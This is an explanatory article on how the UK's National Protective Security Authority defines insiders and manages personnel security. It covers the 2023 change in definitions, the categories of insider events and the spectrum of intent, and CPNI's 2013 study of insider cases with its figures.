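# How the UK's protective security authority defines insiders and manages personnel security

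## What is NPSA, and what is personnel security?

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is the British government's adviser on physical and personnel security. It is part of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency (formally the Security Service), and is a "national technical authority", which means roughly the government's designated source of expertise in one field. Physical security includes fences, locks, guards and vehicle barriers. Personnel security is the set of policies and procedures that make people with access to an organisation less likely to misuse or mishandle that access. Since 2023, NPSA has used the word "insider" for anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, whether or not they mean harm.

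### From CPNI to NPSA

The government set up the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre in 1999 to reduce the risk of electronic attack on the systems the country depends on. A unit inside MI5, the National Security Advice Centre, gave security advice to other parts of government. The two merged on 1 February 2007 to form the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which gave the operators of essential services a single source of advice on physical, personnel and information security.

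That arrangement lasted nine years, until 2016. The cyber work then moved to the new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and CPNI kept the rest.

NPSA says that its predecessor, CPNI, focused primarily on terrorist threats to critical national infrastructure, and that the name changed because of the growing threat of foreign states stealing science and technology. Ministers announced the new body on 13 March 2023. The Home Office press release, *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023), cited Chinese state espionage against businesses, including stolen intellectual property, the exploitation of academic research and deceptive approaches on professional networking sites. Deceptive approaches work only if an employee responds, so the wider remit made insiders more central to NPSA's work.

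NPSA took over all of CPNI's work and gained a much larger audience. At its launch, it said it aimed to reach ten times as many customers by 2025. That target counts the organisations that receive the advice but doesn't measure whether the advice prevents harm.

Two other national technical authorities work alongside NPSA, according to its *Contact Us* page. NCSC covers cyber security, and the UK National Authority for Counter Eavesdropping covers technical security, which, as its name suggests, largely means stopping people from listening in. Responsibilities are divided by type of defence, and a single incident can easily involve more than one authority. Suppose an employee copies confidential files the week before leaving for a competitor. NCSC's remit covers how the company configured the file server and kept its logs, while NPSA's covers whether anyone had noticed the employee's growing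 resentment and whether the company had a procedure for departing staff. The two bodies run some work jointly, such as Secure Innovation, a campaign for young technology companies and their investors.

### Whom it advises, and who can compel

NPSA's core customers are government, other sensitive sectors and, above all, critical national infrastructure. A facility, system or network is officially critical if its loss or compromise could do major damage to essential services, or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Some sites, such as civil nuclear and chemical plants, qualify because they are dangerous in themselves. NPSA says there are 13 infrastructure sectors but lists 14: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, data centres, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. The list includes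 data centres but has no separate entry for companies that train AI models.

NPSA has built a second audience beyond this core, made up of universities, start-ups, event venues and firms that trade abroad. Its *Specialised Guidance* now includes advice for academics in international collaborations, early-stage investors, and people who rent desks or laboratory benches in shared buildings. NPSA provides most of this advice through campaigns and self-service pages online, with some in-person contact, so a small company probably deals with NPSA mainly through its website.

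NPSA cannot make anyone follow the guidance on its website, and it does not license, inspect or fine. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014), a guide to managing staff after they join, opens with the caution that it does not replace an organisation's existing procedures, and recommends that employers take professional advice, particularly on employment law. The lead government department for each sector decides which assets are critical and is responsible for making sure they are protected.

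A department or regulator can, however, turn this kind of advice into something close to an obligation, as in the water industry in England and Wales. Section 208 of the Water Industry Act 1991 lets ministers issue security directions to water companies. The current direction dates from 2022. According to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Security and Emergencies* page, the Inspectorate enforces it by reviewing each company's annual self-assessment, carrying out audits and taking action where needed. The direction's general duty, reproduced in The Water Report's *Ministers publish new security and emergency measures direction* (2022), requires a company to "have regard to any relevant guidance", along with best practice and long-term risks to national security.

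A duty to "have regard" to guidance is weaker than a duty to follow it, but the Inspectorate has set more specific requirements. Since 1 March 2022 it has required water companies to carry out role-based risk assessments, which rate the harm that each job would allow its holder to do. The same technique is the basis of NPSA's framework, although the Inspectorate refers only to "protective security guidance" and does not name NPSA as its source. In April 2024 the Inspectorate gave companies a year's notice that it would want audit evidence of their personnel security.

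The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025* reports that ten companies lowered their own ratings on the outcomes the audit covered, and the Inspectorate concluded that most companies had been overestimating their compliance. The weaknesses included unreturned keys, thin checks on contractors, and no proper checks on staff who moved internally into sensitive posts. Three years after the requirement began, some companies had a backlog of role-based assessments or had done none. The industry had a statutory direction, a named inspector and ample warning, so it would be surprising if uptake were better among start-ups and universities, where there is usually no inspector to check whether they follow the advice.

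Because NPSA is part of MI5, it is not a public body for the purposes of the Freedom of Information Act and does not process requests under it. Outsiders who want to check its work therefore cannot use the Act to obtain the research behind its advice.

### Security against people who are allowed in

Personnel security deals with the risk from people who have permission to enter an organisation's sites or use its systems. Physical security keeps unauthorised people out of the sites, and cyber security keeps them out of the systems. Organisations have tended to address personnel security last. *Employment Screening Guidance for the Water Industry 2018* (2018), from Water UK, the trade body for water companies, said personnel and information security were just as important as physical controls but were "the two most immature areas" in the sector.

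In the 2014 guide, NPSA gives personnel security four aims. An employer should try to avoid recruiting people who are likely to present a security concern, and make existing staff less likely to become one. It should also reduce the risk of insider activity and protect its assets, investigating where suspicion arises, and keep all these measures in proportion to the risk. Proportion matters because excessive measures waste money and can damage the trust and confidence implied in an employment contract, which may alienate staff whose goodwill the employer needs. Staff are also more likely to work around procedures that get in the way of their jobs.

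Other official definitions are narrower. ProtectUK, a police advice site, describes personnel security as managing the risk that people exploit "legitimate access to an organisation's assets or premises for unauthorised purposes", and the government's own security profession uses nearly the same words in its skill definition for *Applied Personnel Security*. Neither definition covers accidents, such as an employee leaving a laptop on a train. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* also centred its definition of an insider on exploitation, but added that its guidance would help with breaches that staff cause through ignorance of the rules or under pressure of work.

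In the police definition, an asset is anything whose loss or damage would hurt the organisation. NPSA's current list of an organisation's resources includes people, information, technology, facilities and processes, so a payroll procedure is an asset. An employee who secretly alters that procedure to pay a friend commits what the 2014 guide calls process corruption, one of the more common insider acts it lists. Legitimate access is access that the organisation granted, whether through a pass, a key, a password or an invitation to a meeting. It still counts as legitimate if the person misuses it. Contractors, agency workers and business partners can all have legitimate access.

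"Threat" and "risk" also have separate meanings. NPSA's *Role Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* defines a threat as a hostile actor's intent and capability to act against the organisation, and risk as the likelihood of such an action together with its impact. A bitter employee may therefore pose only a small risk if they have no access to anything valuable. Employees with access to everything pose some risk even when they are content, because people make mistakes and circumstances change.

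A pharmacy might protect its stockroom with a steel door, an alarm and a camera. A burglar has to defeat all three, but the assistant who locks up at night has the door code and switches the alarm on and off as part of the job. If the assistant takes home a few boxes of painkillers, the door and alarm still work as intended, and the camera records a member of staff in the stockroom, where staff are supposed to be. A thicker door wouldn't help, but a stock count by a second person might, as might a manager who knows that the assistant is in debt.

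In a real case from the Drinking Water Inspectorate, thieves entered a critical water site, where they stole fuel from tankers and had access to parts of the treatment process. They did not damage the fence or the gates. A few days earlier, the company had replaced a worn padlock on the main gate and kept the same combination. The Inspectorate could not tell whether the thieves knew the combination. If they did, it could have come from anyone who had ever used that gate, including people who had left long ago, and a higher fence would not have stopped them from getting in.

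In his textbook on the subject, Paul Martin, a behavioural scientist who once headed CPNI, describes insider risk as the problem and personnel security as the means of tackling it. In *Ten Top Tips on Insider Risk*, an article for CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, he argues that insiders call for a different sort of security response from external threats. NPSA goes further, arguing that better external defences can make insider risk worse, because recruiting an insider becomes a more attractive way in as physical and cyber measures improve. This argument appeared in the 2014 guide and remains almost word for word in NPSA's *Insider Risk Guidance*, last updated in April 2025. The reasoning about incentives is hard to fault, but NPSA gives no figures to show how often attackers actually turn to recruiting staff when external defences improve.

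Employment screening and national security vetting are often confused, partly because NPSA's framework puts both under a single heading, "Employment Screening & Vetting". Employers use employment screening to decide whether somebody is suitable for a job. They confirm the person's identity and right to work, check qualifications and past employment, and for some posts ask about criminal convictions or debts. National security vetting is a government process that leads to a security clearance, and a company cannot run it independently. Both are most effective at the start of a job, which limits what they can do. In CPNI's study of insider cases, people who had joined with no malicious intent carried out about three-quarters of the acts. Much of the guidance therefore deals with what happens after someone has started work.

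### The main documents

Five publications contain the core of the advice. In date order:

- **2013:** the Insider Data Collection Study, in which CPNI analysed insider cases from the UK and overseas to find out how they happened and what could have prevented them.
- **April 2014:** *Ongoing Personnel Security*, a good practice guide for human resources staff, security managers and line managers, now in circulation under NPSA's name.
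- **May 2023:** NPSA's revised definitions of insider, insider risk, insider threat and insider event.
- **July 2023:** NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Framework*, a plan for a whole programme, from board support and risk assessment to screening, monitoring and investigation.
- **2026:** *Setting the foundations*, five principles that restate the approach for newcomers and practitioners alike, which an American water-security body outlined that March in WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026).

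## Whom does NPSA call an insider, and what changed in 2023?

Until May 2023, CPNI and then NPSA used "insider" for a person who abused their access or intended to. NPSA now uses it for all current and former members of the workforce. Most people covered by the old definition now come under a separate term, "insider threat". NPSA also defined "insider risk" and "insider event" at the same time.

### The old definition

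CPNI defined an insider narrowly, as someone who "exploits, or has the intention to exploit, their legitimate access" to the organisation's assets "for unauthorised purposes".

Exploiting access means taking advantage of it, so the definition leaves out people who cause damage by accident. The words about intention extend it to people who have yet to act, such as a clerk who has agreed to sell a customer list but hasn't copied it yet. Only the clerk and the buyer may know about the plan, so an employer using this definition could never be sure its list of insiders was complete.

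"Legitimate access" excludes burglars and hackers, who never had permission. It is less clear whether it covers former staff. CPNI said that an insider could be a full-time or part-time employee, a contractor or a business partner, and the 2014 guide *Ongoing Personnel Security* adds temporary, seconded and agency workers. Neither list includes people who have left. A former employee who logs in with a password that nobody cancelled once had legitimate access but arguably no longer does.

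The last phrase, "for unauthorised purposes", makes the definition depend on purpose rather than harm. A hospital receptionist who looked up a neighbour's medical records out of curiosity met the definition, even if no harm resulted. An engineer who broke a security rule to finish a piece of work did not meet it, because the company wanted the work finished.

### The four terms in use since May 2023

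In its announcement of the change, NPSA defined an insider as anyone who "has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of the organisation's resources".

This definition does not refer to exploitation, purpose or wrongdoing. The words "previously had" include former staff with no time limit, so a summer intern from 1998 is still an insider. The reference to knowledge matters most for people who have left, because they keep what they know after handing back their passes. It may also cover people who never had a pass, such as a consultant the company briefed by telephone.

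**Insider risk** is the likelihood that an insider's action or inaction will cause the organisation harm or loss, together with the impact if it does. A night guard who skips the rounds, for example, adds to this risk through inaction. Every member of staff is an insider and so carries some insider risk, which an employer can estimate without suspecting anybody.

**Insider threat** means an insider, or group of insiders, who "either intends to or is likely to cause harm or loss". This is the nearest equivalent to the old definition of "insider", but the test is now harm to the organisation rather than unauthorised purpose. A hospital receptionist who looks someone up out of curiosity might not meet it if the lookup causes the hospital no harm or loss.

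**Insider event** means activity by an insider, intentional or not, that "could result in, or has resulted in, harm or loss". The word "could" means that the definition covers near misses, such as a safe that somebody left open overnight but nobody touched. NPSA's definition of insider risk includes inaction, but its definition of an insider event mentions only activity. On a strict reading, which NPSA is very unlikely to have intended, forgetting to close the safe contributes to insider risk but is not an insider event.

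### Why NPSA changed the definition

NPSA's first argument rested on research indicating that people with legitimate access cause harm or loss unintentionally as well as deliberately. It also wanted customers to absorb a message it still repeats: "If you have people, you have insider risk". Under the old wording, an employer that had never caught anyone could say it had no insiders and conclude that it didn't need to act. Paul Martin, the former head of CPNI, says in CREST's recorded discussion *In Pursuit of Insider Risk* that he often met organisations that accepted the risk in theory but thought they were free of it because they had had no major incident. He thinks such organisations probably have poor personnel security and can't detect the problem.

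NPSA also wanted to end confusion over terms. CPNI had defined only "insider", so its vocabulary did not distinguish the community in which the risk sits from the individuals who become a threat. People used the various terms interchangeably and often in the wrong context. This problem was not new or confined to Britain. Bishop and Gates (2008), in *Defining the Insider Threat*, observed that government bodies, research organisations and universities had all studied insider threats without reaching a consistent definition, and argued that this hindered research on detection.

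The remaining reason was that others define insiders similarly. A rapid review of the literature found that most definitions of an insider depend on access and leave out exploitation and malice. NPSA added that close partners had recently made similar changes to their definitions, and named the US government and CERT, a cyber security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The announcement doesn't list or count the definitions reviewed, so readers can't tell how large the majority was. A majority also doesn't show that a broad definition works better, although a shared definition makes it easier to exchange guidance and cases.

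Parts of the change have parallels in published work. Reveraert and Sauer (2021), in *Redefining insider threats*, proposed separate terms for insider hazards and insider threats, much as NPSA separated risk from threat. Rowlingson, in *Inside and Out?*, had proposed a broad definition that includes privileged skills and knowledge. He contrasted it with the narrow, traditional view of an insider as someone with privileged access to computer systems.

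NPSA said it was vital to evaluate whether the new terms made things clearer for its customers, and asked them for feedback. It also promised to update its existing guidance to match.

### Five people at one company

Suppose a company makes control systems for railway signals. One of its engineers is loyal and careful and has worked there for eleven years. Another emails design files to her personal account to finish a report at the weekend, knowing that company policy forbids it. A former employee retired two years ago, bears no grudge and still remembers how the test systems work. A contractor who maintains the network sells a working login to a criminal group. A fifth person has never worked for or with the company, but has spent years repairing the same control systems for railways abroad and knows their weaknesses.

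| Person | Insider under the old definition? | Insider now? | Insider threat now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Engineer who emails files home | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Former employee | No | Yes | No |
| Contractor selling access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsider who knows the systems | No | Probably not | Only if an insider |

The company had one insider under CPNI's definition and has at least four under NPSA's. Only the contractor is an insider under both.

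The change makes the most practical difference to the engineer who emails the files. Under the old wording she had broken a company rule but was not an insider. Now her Friday email is an insider event, because a break-in to her personal account could harm the company, even if none ever happens. The company has a reason to record what happened and find out why she couldn't do the work on a company laptop.

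For the loyal engineer and the retired employee, the new label only means that the company should consider their access and knowledge. For the retired employee, that might mean checking that the old login no longer works.

### Two unclear points in the wording

Whether the outsider counts depends on whether "authorised" in "authorised access to or knowledge of" applies to both nouns or only to "access". The second reading would erase the difference between insiders and outsiders, because anyone who knows the organisation's resources would be an insider, including the repairer abroad, a journalist who has studied the company for years and a burglar who has watched the guards change shift.

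NPSA almost certainly means authorised knowledge. Its guidance on role-based risk assessment gives full-time and part-time employees, contractors and business partners as examples of insiders, and describes the workforce as those with legitimate access. The 2023 announcement also describes insider risk as coming from everyone "inside" the organisation. Rowlingson's definition avoids the problem because it covers only knowledge that is privileged to the organisation or under its control.

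*Malicious Insider Risk* (2025), from Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), defines an insider as anyone to whom an organisation has given authorised access, including past and present employees, contractors and visitors. The definition leaves out knowledge, which CISC covers when it discusses which roles carry more risk, such as IT architects and facility managers. This makes the definition simpler, though it might miss a consultant who was briefed by telephone and had no access to anything. Authorised access can be broad enough to include visitors, so NPSA's wording would presumably also cover a courier who once signed in at reception.

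The other unclear point is more serious, because it affects what an employer may say about a named person. An insider who is merely "likely" to cause harm is an insider threat, even without intending it, but NPSA doesn't say how likely the harm has to be or who should judge that. If the engineer in Derby emails files home every week and her personal account has a weak password, harm may well be likely. She would then be called an insider threat, as would the contractor who sold the login.

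There is a case for including people like the engineer, because an employer that had to prove intention before acting would often act too late, and a careless administrator can do more damage than a spiteful clerk. But most people would hear "insider threat" as an accusation. The label also fits poorly with NPSA's role-based guidance from the same spring, in which a threat comes from a hostile actor, since the engineer has no hostile intent. A manager writing about her would do better to describe what she did and leave out the label.

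### The five principles of 2026

The five principles in NPSA's *Setting the foundations*, as WaterISAC outlined them, are:

1. Adopt a shared language.
2. Broaden the understanding of potential insider threats, using categories of the most common events.
3. Consider a "spectrum of intent" that runs from unintentional to intentional activity.
4. Detect signs of insider risk and de-escalate it. Signs are often visible along the critical pathway, a model of how a trusted person comes to cause harm.
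5. Lay the foundations for effective interventions, chiefly a good security culture and a workplace that offers fewer opportunities for insider events.

The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) adopted the principles the same year. The headings of its *Secure your team* are nearly the same as NPSA's, and its definitions of insider, insider risk and insider threat match NPSA's word for word. Only the fourth term differs, with NZSIS using "insider act" where NPSA uses "insider event". But NZSIS's August 2026 threat report, *New Zealand’s Security Threat Environment*, uses "insider events" in its summary of the fifth principle.

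NZSIS investigates insider threats within the New Zealand government, so its adoption of the vocabulary suggests that people who handle real cases find it usable. This gives the principles some support but adds little evidence about whether they reduce harm, because NZSIS adopted the British approach without reporting a test of it.

### What can an insider event be?

NPSA sorts insider events into five broad categories, and it has revised the list since the new definitions came in. The spring 2023 list is in the role-based guidance. By October 2024, NPSA was using the later list in its *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a series of free online modules, and it kept that list when it updated the page in November 2025. NZSIS uses the later categories and divides each one further.

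| NPSA, spring 2023 | NPSA, by October 2024 | NZSIS's subdivisions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information | Unauthorised disclosure or theft of information | State espionage; corporate espionage; personal theft of intellectual property; disclosure to the media |
| Process corruption | Process corruption | Fraud; criminal facilitation; abuse of power; malign influence |
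| Facilitation of third-party access | Facilitation of third-party access | Access to buildings or assets; to IT systems; to people |
| Physical sabotage, and electronic sabotage as a separate type | Sabotage | Physical; electronic; reputational |
| No equivalent | Violence | Sexual or violent crime; terrorism |

Among the subdivisions, criminal facilitation means using the organisation's data to help organised crime. Malign influence means manipulating what people think or do in subversive, deceptive or coercive ways. An example of access to people is an assistant arranging a private meeting with a minister for a stranger who seeks improper influence. Reputational sabotage means deliberately spreading false information about the organisation. A single case can fall into several categories, as when an insider lets somebody into a building to commit sabotage or an assault.

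In 2023 NPSA gave taking a hammer to a server as an example of physical sabotage, and using malware to corrupt data as an example of electronic sabotage. Grouping them is reasonable because they may cause a company the same loss, but an employer may still want to consider them separately because the staff who could prevent them often work in different departments.

The addition of violence matters more. NPSA's October 2023 article *Be Insider Risk Ready* had already included physical harm by people in privileged positions among its examples. In his article for CREST, Martin points out that trusted insiders have assassinated political leaders and that suicidal pilots have crashed airliners with everyone on board. He says insiders have killed many hundreds of people, while as far as he knows no one has yet died as a direct consequence of a cyber attack.

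*An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, discusses Wayne Couzens, the serving Metropolitan Police officer who murdered Sarah Everard. It treats the murder as an example of insider risk because Couzens exploited his role and because the crime damaged the reputation the police depend on. He has no obvious place in the spring 2023 list but does have one in the later list. NPSA's definitions, however, count only harm or loss to the organisation. On a strict reading, the murder is an insider event because it harmed the Metropolitan Police, and the harm to Everard does not count.

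The categories also suit deliberate acts better than accidents. Disclosure is the exception, since NPSA's 2023 examples include both a client database passed to a competitor and a document attached to an email by mistake. But a technician who deletes the wrong database causes the kind of damage that NPSA now puts under sabotage, though few people would call it that. Most of NZSIS's subdivisions, such as espionage and fraud, require intent. An employer using the list to identify its risks could easily overlook the accidents that the new definition was meant to cover. NPSA does tell employers to look beyond the listed types when they assess roles, and accidents are a good reason to do so.

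### The spectrum of intent

The categories describe what happened, and the spectrum of intent describes the insider's state of mind. NZSIS divides the spectrum into unwitting, influenced and deliberate insiders, with seven sub-types in total.

Unwitting insiders may be naive, follow poor practice or be negligent. A naive insider is the victim of a trick, such as a guard who admits a visitor with a fake pass. Someone with poor practice breaks a rule without realising it, for example by missing a step when locking a door and leaving it unlocked. A negligent insider knows the rule and breaks it without intending harm. NZSIS's example is a person who emails sensitive information to an insecure personal account to finish a task at home, as the engineer in Derby did. She knew she was breaking the policy, so "unwitting" describes her only if it refers to the harm.

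Influenced insiders act because of outside pressure or reward. Coerced insiders fear what will happen if they refuse, perhaps because someone has threatened their family. Incentivised insiders act mainly for personal benefit, and NZSIS gives the example of a person who takes money to let someone into an operating system.

Deliberate insiders knowingly seek to cause harm or loss. Self-initiated insiders join honestly and later misuse their access, for instance by leaking documents. Seeded insiders join to exploit the access the job gives them. NZSIS's example of a seeded insider is confusing because it includes a foreign state co-opting someone who is already an insider. That person did not join to exploit their access and would fit better under "influenced".

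The case of the contractor in Derby shows how small the difference between an influenced and a deliberate insider can be. He is an incentivised insider if the criminals approached him with an offer, but presumably a self-initiated one if he advertised the login himself. He knew just as much and did the same damage either way, so the distinction is a poor guide to blame. It is useful for prevention, because a company can encourage staff to report approaches from strangers, whereas there is no such warning when the idea is the employee's own.

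CPNI's old definition fits the four sub-types from coerced to seeded, all of whom exploit their access or intend to. The 2023 change added the three unwitting sub-types. NPSA and NZSIS both stress that different sub-types need different remedies. Checks before employment might catch a seeded insider, while a coerced one needs someone they can safely tell. Where a door only seems to be locked, a better lock would probably help more than either measure.

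NZSIS also asserts that insider acts are more often unintentional than deliberate. This is plausible, since people often send emails to the wrong person, but NZSIS gives no figures. The proportion would depend heavily on how minor a mistake can be and still count as an insider act.

### A word that covers everyone

If everybody in a company is an insider, calling someone an insider means only that they work there or used to. Martin raises a version of this objection in *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a London defence and security think tank. He accepts the logic of the new definition but worries about how it sounds to staff. "Insider" had long suggested treachery, and a company that carelessly applies the word to its entire workforce may seem to be telling them that no one can be trusted.

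A broad definition also makes it easy to produce alarming numbers. In *Be Insider Risk Ready*, NPSA wrote that insider events were "on the rise" and reported that 92% of global security chiefs expected them to affect their organisation within a year. The figure comes from interviews with 1,750 chief security officers, which the security companies Allied Universal and G4S commissioned. NPSA doesn't say what those officers counted as an insider event. Its own definition includes every mistake that could have caused harm, so nearly every organisation could expect an insider event within a year. The figure also doesn't show that insider events have increased, because it only measures what the officers expected in the coming year.

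Martin prefers to define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, whether intentionally or unwittingly. The organisation has trusted this person with access. At the company in Derby, his definition covers the contractor and the engineer who emailed the files. It excludes her loyal colleague and the retired employee, who have done nothing harmful, and the repairer abroad, whom the company never trusted with anything. His definition is wider than CPNI's and much narrower than NPSA's. It also reserves the word's negative tone for people whose behaviour gives some cause for it. In the RUSI commentary, Martin extends it to AI systems, whereas NPSA's definition is limited to persons.

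The word "betrays" is the weak point in Martin's definition. The definition includes a guard who was fooled by a good forgery, though few people would say he had betrayed his employer. It also identifies people by how they behave, which suits an investigator better than a planner. A company deciding how many people should hold the keys to a server room has to think about all of them, and nearly all will never have betrayed anyone.

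NPSA's announcement came before Martin's commentary, but it contains an answer to the objection. The broad word "insider" is tolerable because NPSA has a separate term, "insider threat", for the few who intend harm or are likely to cause it, while risk applies to everyone with access. This distinction is reasonable, and it lets an employer discuss the risk in a job without insulting the person who does it. However, NPSA's new vocabulary has no single term for the exact group that CPNI used to call insiders, because "insider threat" also includes the dangerously careless and may exclude people who misuse their access harmlessly.

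NPSA itself does not always keep the terms apart. Its online modules define all four correctly, but the description of the opening module includes "a reflection on the pathway to becoming an insider". That phrase makes sense only under the old definition, because under the new one a person becomes an insider on the first day at work. The transcript also gives accidents and bribery as examples of different types of "insider threat". In *Be Insider Risk Ready*, NPSA wrote that insider events happen when people in a workforce "act against the interest of the organisation", then gave the official definition, which includes unintentional acts. In the CREST discussion, which took place after the change, Martin still called the field's terminology "awful" and complained that people use its terms interchangeably.

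*Ongoing Personnel Security*, a 2014 guide still on NPSA's website, uses the old definition of an insider as someone who exploits their access or intends to. The police science article on Couzens quotes that definition as NPSA's current one in its main text, and only a footnote explains that NPSA used it until 2023. CPNI also used the old definition for its 2009 and 2013 studies of insider cases. The figures in those studies therefore describe people who exploited their access, and do not apply to "insiders" in the present sense.

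Other agencies distinguish the meanings more simply, by adding an adjective. CISC defines "insider" broadly and writes "malicious insider" when it means someone who intends harm. NCSC's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, which is also on NPSA's website, defines "malicious insider activity" as a person with legitimate access exploiting their position for unauthorised purposes, almost the same words that CPNI once used to define an insider. An employer could do the same in its own policy, so that staff would not have to learn four definitions to understand whom it meant.

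## What did the UK's study of insider cases find?

CPNI published the main findings of its Insider Data Collection Study in 2013. The study used the old definition, so it covered only people who had exploited their access or intended to. It found that most of them had begun to misuse their access on their own initiative after starting the job, and few had taken the job in order to do so. It also found that many of their employers had weak supervision and lax security habits, and had missed signs of trouble. NPSA still quotes these findings.

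### The cases

CPNI drew its cases from the UK and overseas, and papers that cite the study report a sample of 120. NPSA repeats the results in later guides without saying which years the cases came from, how CPNI obtained them or how analysts decided what had motivated each person. It also gives no breakdown by sex, age or type of contract, and no figures for how long the misuse lasted.

The missing method matters because a case's source affects what an analyst can learn from it. Prosecution files probably contain more about money than about grievances, while personnel files may well contain more about grievances. A study that relied mainly on prosecutions could therefore make greed look more common than it is.

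CPNI's short paper *Insider misuse of IT systems* (May 2013) gives a better idea of the cases themselves. It comes from a separate programme on cyber insiders, so its examples may not all be in the main study. But CPNI wrote that the examples, most of them anonymous, were representative of real cases it had collected.

### Who started it

In a ten-step plan for reducing insider risk, NPSA quotes the study's best-known result, that 76% of cases were self-initiated and 6% resulted from deliberate infiltration. Self-initiated means that the person saw an opportunity to exploit their access once they had the job. Infiltrators sought the job intending to exploit their access. These percentages come to about 91 and 7 of the 120 cases.

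That leaves 18%, or about 22 cases, which NPSA does not explain. They probably include people whom an outsider recruited or pressured after they had joined, since neither label fits them. CPNI's IT paper described attackers who cultivated employees and had them plug in memory sticks carrying malware, usually because tricking staff by email had proved too difficult. CPNI also knew of criminal and terrorist groups that had coerced employees into looking up people or sites. In some of the 22 cases, CPNI may have been unable to tell who had initiated the activity.

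The study classed only 6% of cases as infiltration, but NPSA's 2014 guide could suggest a higher share because it says that people who joined with no malicious intent carried out three-quarters of the acts. Readers could reasonably conclude that the other quarter joined with malicious intent, though an employee whom criminals recruit in their third year may have joined in good faith. If all the unexplained cases were like that, 94% of the insiders joined without malicious intent. "Three-quarters" is therefore probably too low, and seems to restate the 76% figure.

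The guide adds that these employees' "loyalties changed after recruitment". That may be true of many of them, but employees can also act on an opportunity without their loyalties changing. A warehouse worker who never felt much loyalty may start stealing when he discovers that nobody counts the stock. Counting the stock would stop him, but better management might have more effect on a colleague who was once devoted to the company and now resents it.

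### What they did, and why

NPSA lists unauthorised disclosure of information, process corruption, corporate espionage and theft among the more common acts, but does not say how common each one was. Many of the insiders had worked for their organisation for some years before they acted. Their motives included money, revenge, notoriety and political or religious ideology, and some acted out of fear because someone was pressuring them. They often had several motives at once.

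One case in CPNI's IT paper shows how motives can combine. Jessica Harper, who worked in Lloyds Bank's fraud department, stole £2.4 million by submitting false invoices over five years. She felt she deserved the money for working such long hours. An analyst who had to choose a single motive could defend either financial gain or resentment, and the choice would change the study's totals.

The same paper includes two cases of espionage or attempted espionage. Daniel Houghton, who worked for the foreign intelligence service MI6 from 2007 to 2009, copied more than 7,000 top secret files and tried to sell them to the Dutch security services. MI6 found out because the Dutch warned it, and the police arrested him after a sting operation. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, copied documents onto portable media and passed them to Russia for years before anyone caught him. Both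 men had permission to extract files from databases that were closed to most staff, which made the copying hard to detect.

CPNI described many cases of theft by staff who were about to join a competitor. An employee copies designs onto a laptop or emails them to a private account, hoping to make the next job easier or to present the work as their own. Spies use similar methods but are not usually about to change jobs, so a check on people who have resigned would miss them.

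Sabotage cases often began with a grievance. In one case, a programmer who thought his employer undervalued him changed a couple of lines in the software that controlled the company's finances. The software crashed and the company lost a lot of money. Editing that code was part of his job, so nobody noticed what he had done.

Vitek Boden had worked for an Australian company that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a council in Queensland. After he left the company and the council refused to hire him, he tampered with the controls and spilled 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers. CPNI counted him as an insider even though he no longer worked for the company and had never worked for the council, so it evidently did not read its old definition as excluding former staff.

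### What the employers had missed

Insider acts often took place in parts of an organisation where security was generally lax. Most commonly, staff left cabinets unlocked and sensitive papers on desks, shared passwords, and let colleagues use terminals that were already logged on. Nobody enforced the pass rules for restricted areas. Managers either did not know about these habits or failed to deal with them effectively.

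Weak supervision also delayed discovery. According to NPSA's summary of the study, managers often failed to oversee staff properly or to resolve problems at work. As a result, employees became more disaffected, and their absences, poor relationships with colleagues or antisocial behaviour became more frequent or extreme.

NPSA's *Personnel Security Maturity Model*, a scheme for rating how well an organisation manages these risks, describes two further failings from the study. Some organisations had technical or financial audit functions but did not use them regularly or systematically to look for irregularities. In others, one department knew about worrying behaviour but did not tell the rest. The resulting delay allowed some insiders to act and others to carry on for longer.

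Suppose a finance team notices that a clerk keeps overriding a payment limit, and the personnel department knows that he is in a bitter dispute with his manager. Either fact alone could easily have an innocent explanation. If the two departments don't share what they know, nobody has a reason to check the payments.

NPSA says on its web page about monitoring staff that it has frequently found, through its research and its work with organisations, that employees neither report nor challenge unusual behaviour. It does not attribute this finding to the 2013 study or give a figure for it.

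The evidence is stronger for some of these failings than for others. Many offices where nobody has stolen anything also have shared passwords and unlocked cabinets. To show that such habits lead to insider acts, CPNI would have needed to compare its cases with similar organisations that had none, and NPSA reports no such comparison. Hindsight is also a problem, because an investigator who already knows who the culprit was will easily find missed opportunities.

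The finding about audits is more convincing, because an organisation that does not examine its payment records is unlikely to find false invoices in them. However, CPNI observed in the IT paper that in many cases protective monitoring was good enough to show who had committed the crime, but not to detect suspicious activity beforehand. In such cases, a working audit might have ended the misuse sooner without preventing it.

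NPSA relies heavily on these findings. It used the study and its own research and development programme to identify the seven elements of the maturity model, from governance to security culture. Any weakness in the study could therefore affect much of the later advice.

### How reliable is the 6% figure?

Only seven of CPNI's 120 cases were infiltrators, so their share is uncertain. If CPNI had drawn its cases at random from all insider cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for infiltrators and from about 67% to 83% for self-initiated cases (95% intervals). Chance could have doubled or halved the share of infiltrators, but it is very unlikely to have created the large gap between the two groups.

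The sample was not random, however. It could include only cases that had been discovered, and infiltrators may be harder to discover than other insiders. They know from their first day what they intend to do, and some have professional help. Paul Martin says in CREST's recorded discussion that insiders who work with a hostile intelligence agency or an organised crime group will have very good "tradecraft" (the techniques spies use to avoid detection). He notes that some spies operated inside the CIA, MI6 and similar agencies for decades. He thinks this secrecy biases estimates of insider risk downwards.

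The size of the effect depends on how much harder infiltrators are to catch. If they are half as likely to be discovered as other insiders, the 7 in the study represent 14, while the count of 113 other cases stays the same. Infiltrators' true share would then be 14 out of 127, or 11%. The table shows the results for other assumptions.

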